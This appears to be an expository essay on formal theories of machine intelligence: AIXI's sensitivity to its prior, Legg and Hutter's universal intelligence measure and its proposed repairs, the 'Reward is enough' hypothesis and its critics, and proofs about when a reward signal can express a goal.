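One can also keep the measure fixed and change AIXI's prior, the weights it starts with. Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior" makes AIXI follow almost any policy that a computer could carry out, however poor.

In the Two Coins Game, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI guessing 1. AIXI's ordinary prior amounts to a mixture of all the environments it considers possible. Leike and Hutter would add a special environment that behaves exactly like the mixture as long as AIXI guesses 1, and sends it to hell as soon as it does anything else. If the dogmatic prior gives the special environment 100 times the weight of the mixture, the odds stay at 100 to 1 while AIXI keeps guessing 1, because both hypotheses predict the same observations and rewards. If AIXI guessed 2, it would expect hell with probability 100/101, so that guess could be worth at most 1/101, or just under 0.01, even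 if the alternative were perfect. AIXI therefore guesses 1 for as long as it expects this to earn more than 0.01 on average.

With coins that land heads 80% of the time, guessing 1 earns 0.32 a round and guessing 2 would earn 0.64. AIXI can learn the coins' bias by watching them, but it still won't guess 2, because it is wrong about what would happen if it did, and it never tries. The reassuring result about prediction doesn't carry over to agents because a predictor sees the next symbol whether or not its guess was right, whereas an agent sees only the consequences of what it does.

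Leike and Hutter describe a similar failure in which AIXI predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, which is worse than random guessing. They note that AIXI avoids this failure if it maximises only the next reward, because a threat of later punishment then has no effect.

The dogmatic prior has two consequences for universal intelligence:

- For any computable policy, there is a reference machine on which it scores as close as one likes to the maximum. On some machine, even doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy.
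- AIXI can score as close as one likes to the minimum on an ordinary machine, if a dogmatic prior commits it to a sufficiently bad policy.

The proof depends on discounting. A dogmatic prior can make a policy optimal for any chosen number of steps, and discounting makes the rewards after that negligible. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the dogmatic prior to sets of environments that do not contain the mixture. For every environment, it adds a modified copy that punishes any departure from the policy, and gives the copy much more weight than the original.

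These theorems show that bad machines exist, but not that two sensible machines would disagree about AIXI. In each case, someone chooses the machine to help or harm a policy they already know. Leike and Hutter say that such machines should count as unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. The claim that Υ is objective therefore rests on a distinction that its definition doesn't contain.

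Policies cannot be ranked without weights either. Pareto optimality, a minimal standard that needs no weights, requires only that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI meets this standard, but Leike and Hutter prove that every other policy does too. Whenever two policies differ, there is an environment that treats them alike until they choose different actions, then rewards one of them for ever and gives the other nothing. Each policy therefore does better than the other in some environment, and deciding which advantage matters more requires weights.

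### Equal weights and no free lunch

Infinitely many environments cannot all have the same weight, so Hibbard studied a finite version of the measure. Each environment is a machine with a limited number of internal states. Its current state and the agent's action determine the next state, the observation and the reward. All machines with the same number of states have equal weight, and no machine returns to a state it has left.

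Hibbard proved that every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. If the only rewards are 0 and 1, every agent scores one half, whether it plans carefully or acts at random.

For any machine that gives a reward of 0 for a particular action in a particular state, the set also contains a machine that is identical except that it gives a reward of 1 at that point. An agent reaching that state for the first time has the same history in both machines, so it acts the same way in both. Whatever it does, it will meet as many machines that reward the action as machines that don't. An agent therefore gains nothing by learning from the past, because the past contains no information about the future.

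Hibbard argues that the rule against repeated states is realistic, because the second law of thermodynamics prevents the universe from returning exactly to an earlier state. Equal weighting is the unrealistic assumption, because people do predict the future from the past, mostly by noticing that a situation resembles earlier ones. A useful measure has to favour environments in which this works.

Legg and Hutter replied to the original no-free-lunch theorem that it assumes uniform weights, while theirs are not uniform. The same reply answers Hibbard's version. But uneven weights don't guarantee that agents will get different scores. Leike and Hutter constructed a universal machine on which all agents get the same score if only their first m steps count. Suppose the agent has two actions, left and right. Every program begins with m extra bits, one for each step, and if a step's bit is 1, the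 machine swaps left and right at that step. All combinations of these bits are equally likely, so neither action is better than the other at any of the m steps.

Leike and Hutter call the resulting weights the indifference prior. They admit that this machine is unnatural, because even its shortest program has more than m bits. They also admit that the result fails if the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same. The result still shows that Legg and Hutter's reply is incomplete. The weights must be uneven in a way that makes the past a guide to the future, and basing them on program length on some universal machine doesn't ensure this.

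### Reward and punishment

Leike and Hutter asked what other properties a good reference machine should have. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) proposes one answer. It allows rewards between −1 and 1, so that environments can punish agents as well as reward them. Every environment then has a mirror image that reverses the sign of each reward. For example, if a win at chess is worth 1 point, a win in the mirror image is worth −1 point.

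Their proposal is to use a symmetric machine, on which each environment is exactly as complex as its mirror image. Almost any universal machine will do after a small change. Every program must start with one additional bit, which determines whether the machine reverses the rewards. (Alexander and Hutter also exclude environments in which the total reward never settles, such as one that pays 1 and −1 in turn for ever.)

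On a symmetric machine, if two agents are identical except that one mistakes rewards for punishments, their scores are equal in size and opposite in sign. Universal intelligence can therefore be negative. An agent that ignores rewards scores 0, because it loses whatever it gains by luck in one environment when it acts in the same environment with rewards and punishments swapped. Agents that repeat one action forever or act at random therefore score 0. So would Deep Blue, which chooses its moves from the position on the board and would keep trying to win even if it lost points for winning.

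This gives zero a clear meaning, which it lacks in the original measure, where even a random agent has a positive score that depends on the machine. Alexander and Hutter point out that without symmetry, giving most of the weight to an environment that rewards every agent can make every agent's score positive.

The meaning of a negative score is less clear. A person who gets every question wrong in a true-or-false test must know the answers, and an agent that reliably collects punishments may be just as skilled as one that collects rewards. Alexander and Hutter suggest that ignoring the minus sign would give an equally valid measure, which would reflect how well an agent can push its reward to either extreme. The choice between the two measures depends on whether intelligence means performing well or being able to perform well.

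Symmetry excludes some unsuitable machines but leaves most of the choice open. Adding the extra bit to Hibbard's chess machine produces a symmetric machine that gives nearly all the weight to chess and its mirror image. An agent that could play to win or to lose, depending on which earned more reward, would then score very high even if it could do nothing else. Alexander and Hutter suggest that this dependence on the machine may be useful, since one could deliberately measure chess intelligence by choosing a machine on which chess is easy to program. That is a reasonable use of the formula, but it gives each machine its own scale of intelligence instead of providing a single scale.

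### What the repairs give up

One response to bad priors is to change the agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) acknowledges that a bad prior can permanently keep AIXI from acting optimally, and recommends additional exploration, such as Thompson sampling. An agent using Thompson sampling picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then picks again. In the Two Coins Game, it would eventually pick an environment in which guessing 2 is safe, guess 2, and discover its mistake.

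Leike and Hutter discuss another exploring agent, BayesExp, which comes close to optimal performance on average in the long run whatever the reference machine. But to do so, it must sometimes take actions that it expects to be extremely dangerous or to lose a great deal of reward. It could also meet this standard by falling into a trap with hardly any reward, because every action is optimal once none can improve matters. More importantly for the measure, exploration improves the agent without making its score any less dependent on the weights.

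Legg and Hutter suggest constraining the weights directly by allowing only reference machines with few internal states and symbols. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find the most natural machines mathematically, by considering how easily universal machines simulate one another. He looked for a stable set of probabilities over all universal machines, but no such set exists.

Another option is to accept only machines that need short translators to and from some standard machine. Leike and Hutter note that this only moves the choice to the standard machine. The rule may also admit some of the machines it was meant to exclude. With odds of 100 to 1, the dogmatic machine needs a translator of only 7 bits to run the standard machine's programs. The translator in the other direction has to describe the standard machine and the favoured policy, among other things, but a policy such as "always guess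 1" has a very short description. A limit on translator length would therefore mainly exclude dogmatic machines with complicated policies.

Hibbard proposes setting a minimum size for environments, so that one or two very simple ones cannot dominate the score. A minimum isn't enough if the weights still depend on program length, because someone could design a machine on which one environment takes 20 bits, the minimum, and every other environment takes at least 41. The favoured environment would again have almost all the weight. Hibbard's finite measure avoids this by also giving equal weight to all environments of the same size. He sets a maximum size too, which makes the number of environments finite and would allow complex environments to count for more than simple ones.

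Equal weights make all agents tie if states never repeat, so Hibbard then suggests writing the environments as programs in an ordinary programming language that works with numbers. Short programs of this kind tend to respond to similar actions in similar ways, as the physical world does, so an agent can learn from experience. The result is much closer to a usable test than the original formula, but it no longer covers all computable environments. Someone has to choose the language, the two limits and the weight of each size, and Hibbard chooses the language to make the environments resemble our world.

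A more radical fix is to count only tasks that people care about. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues for this on the grounds that agents that start with a good deal of knowledge about Earth do better there than AIXI, and that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. It hardly matters to a passenger that Google's driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

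Excluding all tasks except those of human interest would sacrifice many of the proofs about AIXI. Genewein and colleagues also mention a softer restriction, which keeps the other tasks but gives those of human interest more weight, for instance by using a reference machine on which they have shorter programs. They acknowledge that the choice of machine, often considered irrelevant in theory, may matter in practice. They tentatively suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximately universal predictor or agent on it. The data would then do much to determine how tasks are weighted, as the choice of machine does in the original theory.

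The soft form seems the most promising of these repairs for comparing systems that people intend to use, because it makes the weights an explicit choice. But people would have to agree on which tasks interest them and how much each should count, much as the designers of an IQ test do, and their answers would change over time. The measure would also be deliberately anthropocentric, whereas Legg and Hutter described theirs as "in no way anthropocentric".

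## The hypothesis that reward is enough

Universal intelligence scores an agent without explaining where its abilities came from. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) offers an explanation. It hypothesises that intelligence and the abilities that go with it "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward", meaning that they are a means for an agent to get reward by acting in its environment. On this view, a bat has echolocation because echolocation helps it get more of whatever its reward is. All four researchers worked at DeepMind, where Silver had led the work on programs that play Go. Sutton had co-written the standard textbook on reinforcement learning.

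### Three claims

The paper makes three claims that are easy to run together:

- Abilities such as perception, language and social intelligence can be understood as ways of getting reward.
- A single reward, in a rich enough environment, would be enough to produce these abilities.
- Agents that learn by trial and error could reach general intelligence in this way.

Even if a squirrel's memory helps it eat, it does not follow that hunger alone would produce a memory, or that a program could acquire one by trial and error in a reasonable time. Silver and colleagues offer the claim about trial and error only as a conjecture.

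They also distinguish their hypothesis from a trivial one. A designer can encourage almost any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour, for instance by paying an agent for every grammatical sentence. They mean that abilities will appear even when the reward has nothing to do with them. Suppose an agent gets 1 point for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it may need to recognise pebbles, understand how tides move them, persuade people to help, and eventually quarry its own or found a company. They conclude that many different rewards would lead to similar abilities. (Whether a reward can represent every goal is a separate question.)

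### The squirrel

The paper's main example is a squirrel whose reward is satiation. To keep hunger low, the squirrel must tell good nuts from bad ones, handle them, decide where to hide them and remember where they are. It must also mislead other squirrels about the hiding places, which takes some social intelligence. Even handling a nut is complicated, because nuts vary in shape, branches and leaves get in the way, the weather changes and the squirrel ages. If the reward were survival time or the avoidance of pain, the squirrel would need much the same abilities.

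Silver and colleagues argue that explaining abilities by the reward they help maximise gives a deeper understanding than studying each ability separately. Studying perception as image sorting can show how an animal tells a crocodile from a log. The reward explains why the animal needs this ability, since without it the animal would get eaten. The reward also explains how the abilities come to work together, since they all serve one goal.

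The argument depends heavily on the word "maximise", though. Suppose a squirrel can get 95% of the food it could possibly have by finding, hiding and remembering nuts, and the other 5% by bluffing. It must be able to bluff to maximise its food, but not to do well, and real agents only do well. An ability is therefore likely to appear only if it adds enough reward to justify the resources it requires, which is harder to show than that the ability would help.

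Some abilities also have to exist before any reward arrives. A newborn gazelle may need to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn anything. Silver and colleagues accept this and attribute such knowledge to evolution, with reproductive success as the reward. An animal's abilities then come from both selection for reproductive success over many generations and learning from rewards such as food within one lifetime.

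### Other agents and language

Researchers often use game theory to study social intelligence. They look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Silver and colleagues suggest treating other agents as part of the environment and letting each agent maximise its own reward. This can earn more than playing the equilibrium strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, that strategy is to play each move a third of the time, which breaks even on average against any opponent. But if the opponent plays rock half the time and each of the other moves a quarter of the time, always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. With a stake of one dollar a round, the average profit is 25 cents a round. Once the opponent notices and switches to scissors, the agent has to become unpredictable again, so reward favours hiding one's own weaknesses as well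 as exploiting those of others.

"Reward is enough" argues that predicting the next word in a large collection of text, which language models have learned to do successfully, may not alone produce everything people do with language. Two people carrying an awkward object combine words with gestures and with what they can see. A salesperson chooses words for their effect on the customer. A new disease may require conversations unlike any in the existing text. An agent could learn these other uses of language by maximising reward, since understanding "danger" helps it avoid harm and negotiating helps it get food.

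This shows why an agent among speakers would benefit from learning to speak. It does less to explain how language could start among agents that have none, since a warning is useless if nobody understands it. In *Reward is not enough* (2022), Glukhov adds that literature and philosophy often bring their creators no reward and can leave them much worse off. Such activities may hold societies together, but he argues that this benefit is unreliable because social cohesion also contributes to wars. His examples are evidence against the idea that every use of language earns reward. They are weaker evidence against a reward-based origin of language, because people could have acquired language for its practical benefits and then used it to write novels.

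### One environment or all of them

Silver and colleagues mention Legg and Hutter's definition as a way of measuring general intelligence over a set of environments, but propose understanding general intelligence as maximising a single reward in a single complex environment. An animal lives in one environment but has to forage, fight and flee there, so it has to be flexible to do well.

Υ scores an agent as it is, whereas the hypothesis concerns how an agent in one environment acquires its abilities, and gives no score. Silver and colleagues describe the abilities that arise from different rewards and environments as "incomparable". An expert pebble collector that understood engineering and persuasion could have a low Υ if it did badly in the very simple environments that carry most of the weight in Υ. An agent's Υ would also be the same whether it had learned its behaviour from reward or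 a programmer had written it.

The hypothesis also concerns agents with limited memory that have to act in real time. An agent that stands still to calculate while a lion approaches will lose reward, whereas Υ does not penalise computation.

Using one environment avoids the problem of choosing weights, but someone must still decide which environments count as "rich". Silver and colleagues give the natural world as an example and don't define the term. *Reward is Enough*, a set of slides for a 2025 McGill University course, lists the natural world and perhaps some simulations as rich enough, and most environments in reinforcement learning research as not rich enough. Without an independent test of richness, a supporter of the hypothesis can explain away any failure by saying the environment wasn't rich enough.

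### Circularity and confirmation

In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, Roitblat says the paper's argument is circular. In his summary, intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, reward measures success at achieving them, and maximising reward is therefore enough for intelligence. He compares this to the explanation given by a doctor in Molière that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing property.

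The charge seems fair for general intelligence, because Silver and colleagues define it as flexibly achieving a variety of goals. It is less convincing for memory or perception, which are defined separately. The claim that a hungry squirrel needs a good memory, for example, depends on the forest and would be false in one with plenty of fresh food all year round.

Roitblat also objects that the paper only collects cases that fit its hypothesis. He borrows an example from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, who criticised colleagues for assuming that every feature of an organism is an adaptation. The decorated triangular spaces between the arches of St Mark's in Venice exist because arches that support a dome leave gaps, although they look designed for the decoration. An ability could likewise be a by-product of something else that earned reward, and a story about its purpose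 would still sound plausible.

This is a good objection to the claim about understanding, since almost any ability helps with something. Silver and colleagues also offer some evidence of another kind, from programs that learned Go, chess, video games and robotic grasping by maximising reward, but they concede that these tasks are far narrower than the environments animals face. The McGill slides call the paper a thought experiment, which seems reasonable for most of it.

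The step from reward to particular abilities also has a gap. In the paper's other main example, a kitchen robot maximises cleanliness, so it must learn language to predict messes from conversation and social intelligence to encourage children to be tidier. Glukhov answers that the robot could also keep the kitchen clean by destroying the utensils and the family. It would then have no children to persuade and no need for conversation, though it would probably need other abilities, such as planning, to do this. The same reward in the same kitchen can therefore be compatible with quite different sets of abilities, so one can't infer the abilities from the reward.

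### Economic man and behaviourism

Glukhov compares the hypothesis to *Homo economicus*, the imaginary person in economics who rationally pursues wealth. He argues that real people often don't behave this way. They go on founding companies, though a typical innovator can expect little or no gain because most of the benefit goes to the rest of society. They also go on committing crimes, though a typical criminal earns less over a lifetime than lawful work would have paid.

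These cases mostly show that money isn't the only thing people want. Silver and colleagues don't claim otherwise, nor do they claim that everyone is good at getting what they want. Glukhov anticipates part of this reply and considers adding a sense of calling or fulfilment to the innovator's reward. He objects that once the reward includes everything that might motivate someone, nobody can say what the person is maximising or check whether they are maximising it. This objection is stronger than the examples, but it doesn't apply in the same way to an artificial agent, because its designers know which reward they gave it.

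Glukhov also calls the hypothesis a modern form of behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by an organism's history of stimuli and reinforcement. Silver and colleagues had already replied to this comparison, writing that a reinforcement learning agent can build and use an internal state, such as a memory of what it has seen. Glukhov answers that even radical behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner accepted that internal states exist, but gave them a secondary role.

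He is probably right that the difference is smaller than the paper's single sentence suggests. But he attributes the decline of behaviourism mainly to its thesis that one can explain behaviour without reference to inner mental activity, which Silver and colleagues don't hold. They discuss agents that predict, plan and build models of the world, and leave open which of these methods works best. The hypothesis does share one limitation with behaviourism, in that knowing what an ability is for doesn't explain how it works.

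### What the designers put in

The claim about trial and error relies heavily on AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Its reward was 0 until the end of the game, then 1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It discovered new openings and learned to balance attack and defence, although it received no reward for either. The same method then produced different skills in chess and in shogi, a Japanese game similar to chess.

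Roitblat replies that AlphaZero's designers had already solved much of the problem. They gave it the rules, a representation of the board, a list of possible moves, a method for searching future positions and an opponent of exactly its own strength. It didn't have to learn that it was playing a game, or that players take turns. He sees a precedent in a 1986 program by David Rumelhart and James McClelland that learned the past tenses of English verbs. Critics later showed that the researchers' representation of sounds already contained the information the program needed.

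Silver and colleagues can accept part of this, because their paper allows for innate knowledge, which designers would supply in an artificial agent. However, the more knowledge designers supply, the less of the result is due to reward. Silver and colleagues expect learned knowledge to matter more in richer and longer-lived environments, because nobody can prepare an agent for every possible life. Someone born in the Arctic needs to know about polar bears and ice, and someone born in Africa about lions and savannah. AlphaZero's success doesn't test that expectation, because its environment was simple enough for designers to prepare it in advance.

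Roitblat goes further and argues that reward can only select among actions that already exist. A mouse put in a cave won't learn to fly like a bat. This is true of an agent's basic actions, but a few basic actions can combine into a vast number of behaviours. With four actions, there are about a million sequences of ten steps and about a trillion of twenty. AlphaZero's designers gave it the legal moves, but it discovered openings on its own. The harder problem is finding the useful sequences.

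### How long learning takes

An agent that tries a thousand sequences a second could need 35 years to find the only sequence of twenty steps that earns a reward, if nothing else gives a clue. Reward is enough in principle to identify the right behaviour, but that does little to help someone build the agent.

The pebble example has a similar difficulty. Picking up pebbles earns reward immediately, so an agent would soon learn to do it. Founding a quarrying company earns no reward for a long time and takes the agent away from the beach. An agent that improves its behaviour in small steps may never learn to found the company, even if doing so would eventually bring in far more pebbles.

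Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent will need, and they acknowledge that one can construct environments in which learning fails. They also respond to the worry that a single number is too little to learn from. An agent can learn to predict future reward from what it observes, and then treat a rise in its prediction as a signal, long before the reward arrives. A Go player, for example, can learn from reaching a promising position without waiting for the end of the game. Agents can also learn a model of the world and plan with it, or watch what others do. All of these methods reduce trial and error, but how much they do so in an environment as complicated as ours is an empirical question that the paper leaves to future research.

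### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton returned to the subject four years later in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). By then, language models could write poetry, solve physics problems and summarise legal documents, mostly because they had learned to imitate human text. Silver and Sutton acknowledge this breadth, and admit that earlier reinforcement learning had never moved from simulations with clear rewards to open-ended real-world problems. But they argue that imitation alone is unlikely to take AI beyond human knowledge in many important fields, and that agents should increasingly learn from the results of their own actions.

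They mention the 2021 hypothesis only briefly, and more cautiously. They write that there is "an argument" that a single reward, optimised very effectively, may be enough for broad intelligence. They add in a footnote that the environment may include people and that the reward may depend on human feedback. They focus more on what they call grounded rewards, which come from the consequences of an action. An expert who approves a cake recipe after reading it gives an ungrounded reward, because nobody has baked the cake. Someone who eats the cake and reports that it was good gives a grounded one. An agent that depends on the expert's prior judgement can't discover a good recipe that the expert wrongly thinks is bad.

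Silver and Sutton also concede that a single fixed reward seems unsuitable for an assistant that has to do whatever its user wants. They suggest a reward that changes with the user's goal. If someone asks for help getting fitter, a neural network could combine heart rate, sleep and step counts into a reward, then adjust the mixture based on whether the user says they are satisfied. This is more practical than pebble collecting, but it moves away from the original idea, because people now help to choose and correct the reward, and the agent no longer gets all its abilities from pursuing one simple signal.

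### Reward on top of pretraining

Most of the recent evidence comes from systems that developers first train on human data and then improve with reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton give the example of AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a system that checks proofs. They also quote the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported that its model developed advanced problem-solving strategies when given the right incentives, without anyone teaching it how to solve the problems.

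These results support part of the hypothesis, because they show that reward can produce methods that nobody demonstrated and that starting from human data need not limit a system to what the data contain. But improving at mathematics by being rewarded for correct answers is close to the trivial version of the idea, in which the reward already specifies the ability. The strategies are more interesting evidence because the reward didn't specify them.

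The results don't show that reward would have been enough without pretraining. Only about one in a thousand of AlphaProof's proofs came from people, but those proofs may have made it possible to find the others, so their share doesn't measure their contribution. Silver and Sutton note that strong prior knowledge from human data reduced the need for exploration. That knowledge may be what makes the learning time manageable.

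Language models also raise a problem for the argument about language, because their fluency comes largely from predicting text, which the 2021 paper treated as a specialised objective. Reward could still be enough, since there can be more than one sufficient way to acquire an ability, but the claim matters less in practice if another way is much faster. A defender could reply that people wrote the text while pursuing rewards in a rich environment, so the model's abilities derive from what those people learned. That may be true, but it doesn't show that an agent could acquire the same abilities by pursuing its own rewards.

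Silver has since made a stronger claim than the title of the 2021 paper. According to Fortune (2026), he has argued that reinforcement learning is the only way to build AI that surpasses human knowledge, which would make it necessary as well as sufficient. Success with reinforcement learning wouldn't establish that nothing else works. Researchers disagree about his claim, and The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that some at DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, still expect language models to progress much further.

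Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 and founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that wants to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion. Sequoia Capital, an investor, describes the plan in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as reinforcement learning with no pretraining and no human data. This would test the conjecture about trial and error much more directly than AlphaProof does. If agents trained this way became broadly capable, it would be much harder to object that the capability came from human data, though designers would still have chosen the environment and the learning method.

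Failure would be harder to interpret, because the environment might not have been rich enough. That explanation is more likely if Sutton's recent views are right. He has co-founded another company, Oak Lab, with Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they defend a "big world hypothesis" that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. On this view, an agent that learns only in simulation will always have a poorer environment than the squirrel.

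## Whether a reward signal can stand for a goal

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as achieving goals, but their formula measures it by the reward an agent collects. Substituting reward for goals relies on the reward hypothesis, which Sutton stated in 2004. It holds that every goal or purpose can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. It differs from the 2021 hypothesis that reward is enough, which concerns where abilities come from.

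Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, combine the reward hypothesis with John McCarthy's description of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. If both are right, solving reinforcement learning would also solve artificial intelligence. If the reward hypothesis is wrong, the intelligence measure Υ tests agents on only some of the goals they might have.

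Some goals are easy to translate into a reward signal. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out that researchers also use "goal" for ordinary accomplishments, such as grasping a spoon or getting to the refrigerator. A designer can give a reward of 1 for reaching the refrigerator and 0 for everything else. Goals that involve trade-offs, risk or memory are harder to translate into rewards.

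### From preferences to a number

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a preference ranking of histories, and of lotteries over histories, since an agent can rarely be certain how things will turn out. The ranking may be the agent's or its designer's. They then ask when maximising some reward would produce the same ranking.

Part of the answer comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory. They proved that a ranking of lotteries matches the average of some number, called utility, exactly when it meets four conditions. Bowling and colleagues illustrate them with snacks:

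- Completeness: given any two options, a person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a person who prefers an apple to a banana, and a banana to chocolate, also prefers the apple to the chocolate.
- Independence: a person who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if the banana ranks between the other two, some lottery between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.

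Utility then converts easily into reward. At each step, the designer pays the agent the change in utility that the step has made. If the history so far has a utility of 3 and the next event raises it to 5, the reward is 2. These payments add up to the utility of the whole history, so every goal that meets the four conditions has a matching reward. (Legg and Hutter don't allow negative rewards, but in a task of fixed length a tester can rescale the utility and pay all of it at the end.)

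The drawback is that this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. Most reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the agent's most recent experience and so can be computed without a long memory. A goal must meet a fifth condition to be expressed as a Markov reward.

### The condition on time

Bowling and colleagues call the fifth condition temporal γ-indifference. Suppose that the same event happens before either of two histories. The event may weaken the preference between them, but it must not reverse it, and the factor by which it weakens the preference must depend only on the event. In symbols, if t is the event and h is what follows,

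u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h),

where u is utility, r(t) is the reward for the event and γ(t) is the factor, between 0 and 1.

For example, suppose a holiday is worth 10, a day at home is worth 4, and a train journey worth −1 comes before either. If the journey's factor is 1, the two histories are worth 9 and 3, and the holiday still leads by 6. If the factor is one half, they are worth 4 and 1, and the holiday's lead falls to 3. A factor of 1 for every event gives plain total reward, and a constant factor below 1 gives ordinary discounting.

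Many reasonable preferences fail this test. Someone may prefer dinner to a film, but prefer the film if they have just eaten dinner. The first dinner reverses the preference, so its factor would have to be negative. A reward that did not depend on earlier events would have to be both lower and higher for a film than for dinner.

Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward exists for a goal exactly when the goal meets all five conditions. They therefore conclude that the reward hypothesis holds for these goals and fails for others.

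### Three kinds of task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had earlier approached the question through behaviour. They imagine that Alice has a task in mind and must convey it to Bob, an agent that maximises reward, by choosing a Markov reward. She might think of the task in three ways:

- as a set of acceptable policies, with every other policy unacceptable
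- as a ranking of policies, from excellent ones to those Bob must avoid
- as a ranking of particular courses of events, so that reaching the goal safely within thirty steps might rank above other outcomes

For each kind, Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks have no Markov reward in some environments. One of their examples has only two states and two actions. The states could be a kitchen and a bathroom that a robot goes back and forth between, and the actions could be showing a red or a green light. Alice wants the two rooms to get different colours, but doesn't mind which room gets which. Let a and b be the total rewards for always showing red and green, respectively, in the kitchen, and let c and d be the corresponding totals for the bathroom.

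| Kitchen | Bathroom | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Green | Yes | a + d |
| Green | Red | Yes | b + c |
| Red | Red | No | a + c |
| Green | Green | No | b + d |

The two acceptable policies together earn a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. No choice of numbers therefore lets Alice make each acceptable policy better than either unacceptable one. If she makes the acceptable policies tie for best, the unacceptable ones are just as good.

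*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a more general reason. Under a Markov reward, any policy that mixes the actions of two optimal policies is also optimal. On a grid where the agent knows only its position, no Markov reward can therefore express "always go in the same direction", because if always going left and always going up are both optimal, so is zigzagging between them. A Markov reward also cannot make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy. This failure seems less serious, because a player usually mixes moves to win, and a reward can express winning.

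Tasks without a Markov reward are also common. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets for each variation of the experiment. In nearly every variation, some sets had no Markov reward. The share of sets with a Markov reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also provide an efficient method that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, but it requires an exact description of the environment.

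### What memory repairs

The robot's problem is solved if its state includes the last colour it showed. Alice can then give a reward of 1 whenever the new colour differs from the last one, and both acceptable policies get the maximum reward. The same method works for dinner and the film if the state includes whether the person has eaten. It also works for walking in one direction if the state includes the direction of the first step.

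Rewards in Legg and Hutter's environments can already depend on the whole history, so a task's lack of a Markov reward is no objection to Υ. *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, a workshop paper, reports proofs that several natural classes of task have no scalar Markov reward, including tasks with several objectives and tasks that involve risk aversion. Some of these tasks can be captured by a reward that depends on the history, so they are no objection to Υ either. Others conflict with the four original conditions, and no reward can capture them.

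Suppose a taxi company wants to earn as much as possible per trip while using at most 10 units of energy on average. Plan A earns 5 and uses 10 units. Plan B earns 8 but uses 12, so the company prefers A. Now suppose the company will follow a third plan on half of its trips, and this plan earns 3 and uses 6 units. Combined with A, it earns 4 and uses 8 units on average. Combined with B, it earns 5.5 and uses 9. Both combinations are within the limit, so the company now prefers the one with B. This violates independence, and no reward can reproduce the company's ranking, even with perfect memory. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with such limits can also violate continuity.

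A reward can only partly capture aversion to risk. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses a second number, 0 or 1. Suppose it scores each policy by the average total minus three times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, which scores 1.5 − 0.75, or 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first number always gives a total of 1, which scores 1. The agent must therefore remember the first number, so Bowling and colleagues add it to the state, which lets a reward make the cautious policy optimal. But subtracting the variance also violates independence in general, so no reward reproduces the agent's whole ranking of lotteries.

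Completeness and continuity rule out more goals. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must reject goals whose parts people can't compare or measure on a common scale. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as a possible example. A taxi company violates continuity if it refuses any added risk of death, however small, no matter how much time it would save, because then no lottery between a quick trip and a fatal crash is exactly as good as a slow, safe trip.

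A reward also can't distinguish policies that differ only in situations that never arise. Suppose one guard would refuse a bribe and another would take it. If nobody offers one, both guards produce the same history and earn the same reward. Bowling and colleagues exclude such distinctions from what they count as a goal. Υ partly avoids the problem because it covers many environments, including some in which somebody offers a bribe.

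These exclusions matter more to people who design AI systems than to people who want to measure intelligence. Rewards can express a wide enough variety of goals for a test, including playing chess, foraging and running a company. But an agent that pursues an excluded goal will get a low score for failing at something it wasn't trying to do.

### One reward or several

In *Scalar Reward is Not Enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2023) argue that an agent should receive several separate rewards. An animal has to deal with hunger, thirst, pain and the company of others, but an agent with one reward must either pursue a single objective or combine several into that reward. Silver and colleagues had anticipated this objection, writing that a single reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives".

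Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighting restricts which solutions the agent can find. Suppose a taxi has three plans. One scores 10 for speed and 0 for comfort, another scores 0 for speed and 10 for comfort, and a balanced plan scores 4 for both. If the weights add up to 1, the balanced plan always has a weighted score of 4, while the better of the other two has at least 5. The agent will therefore never choose the balanced plan, whatever the weights, even if every passenger would prefer it.

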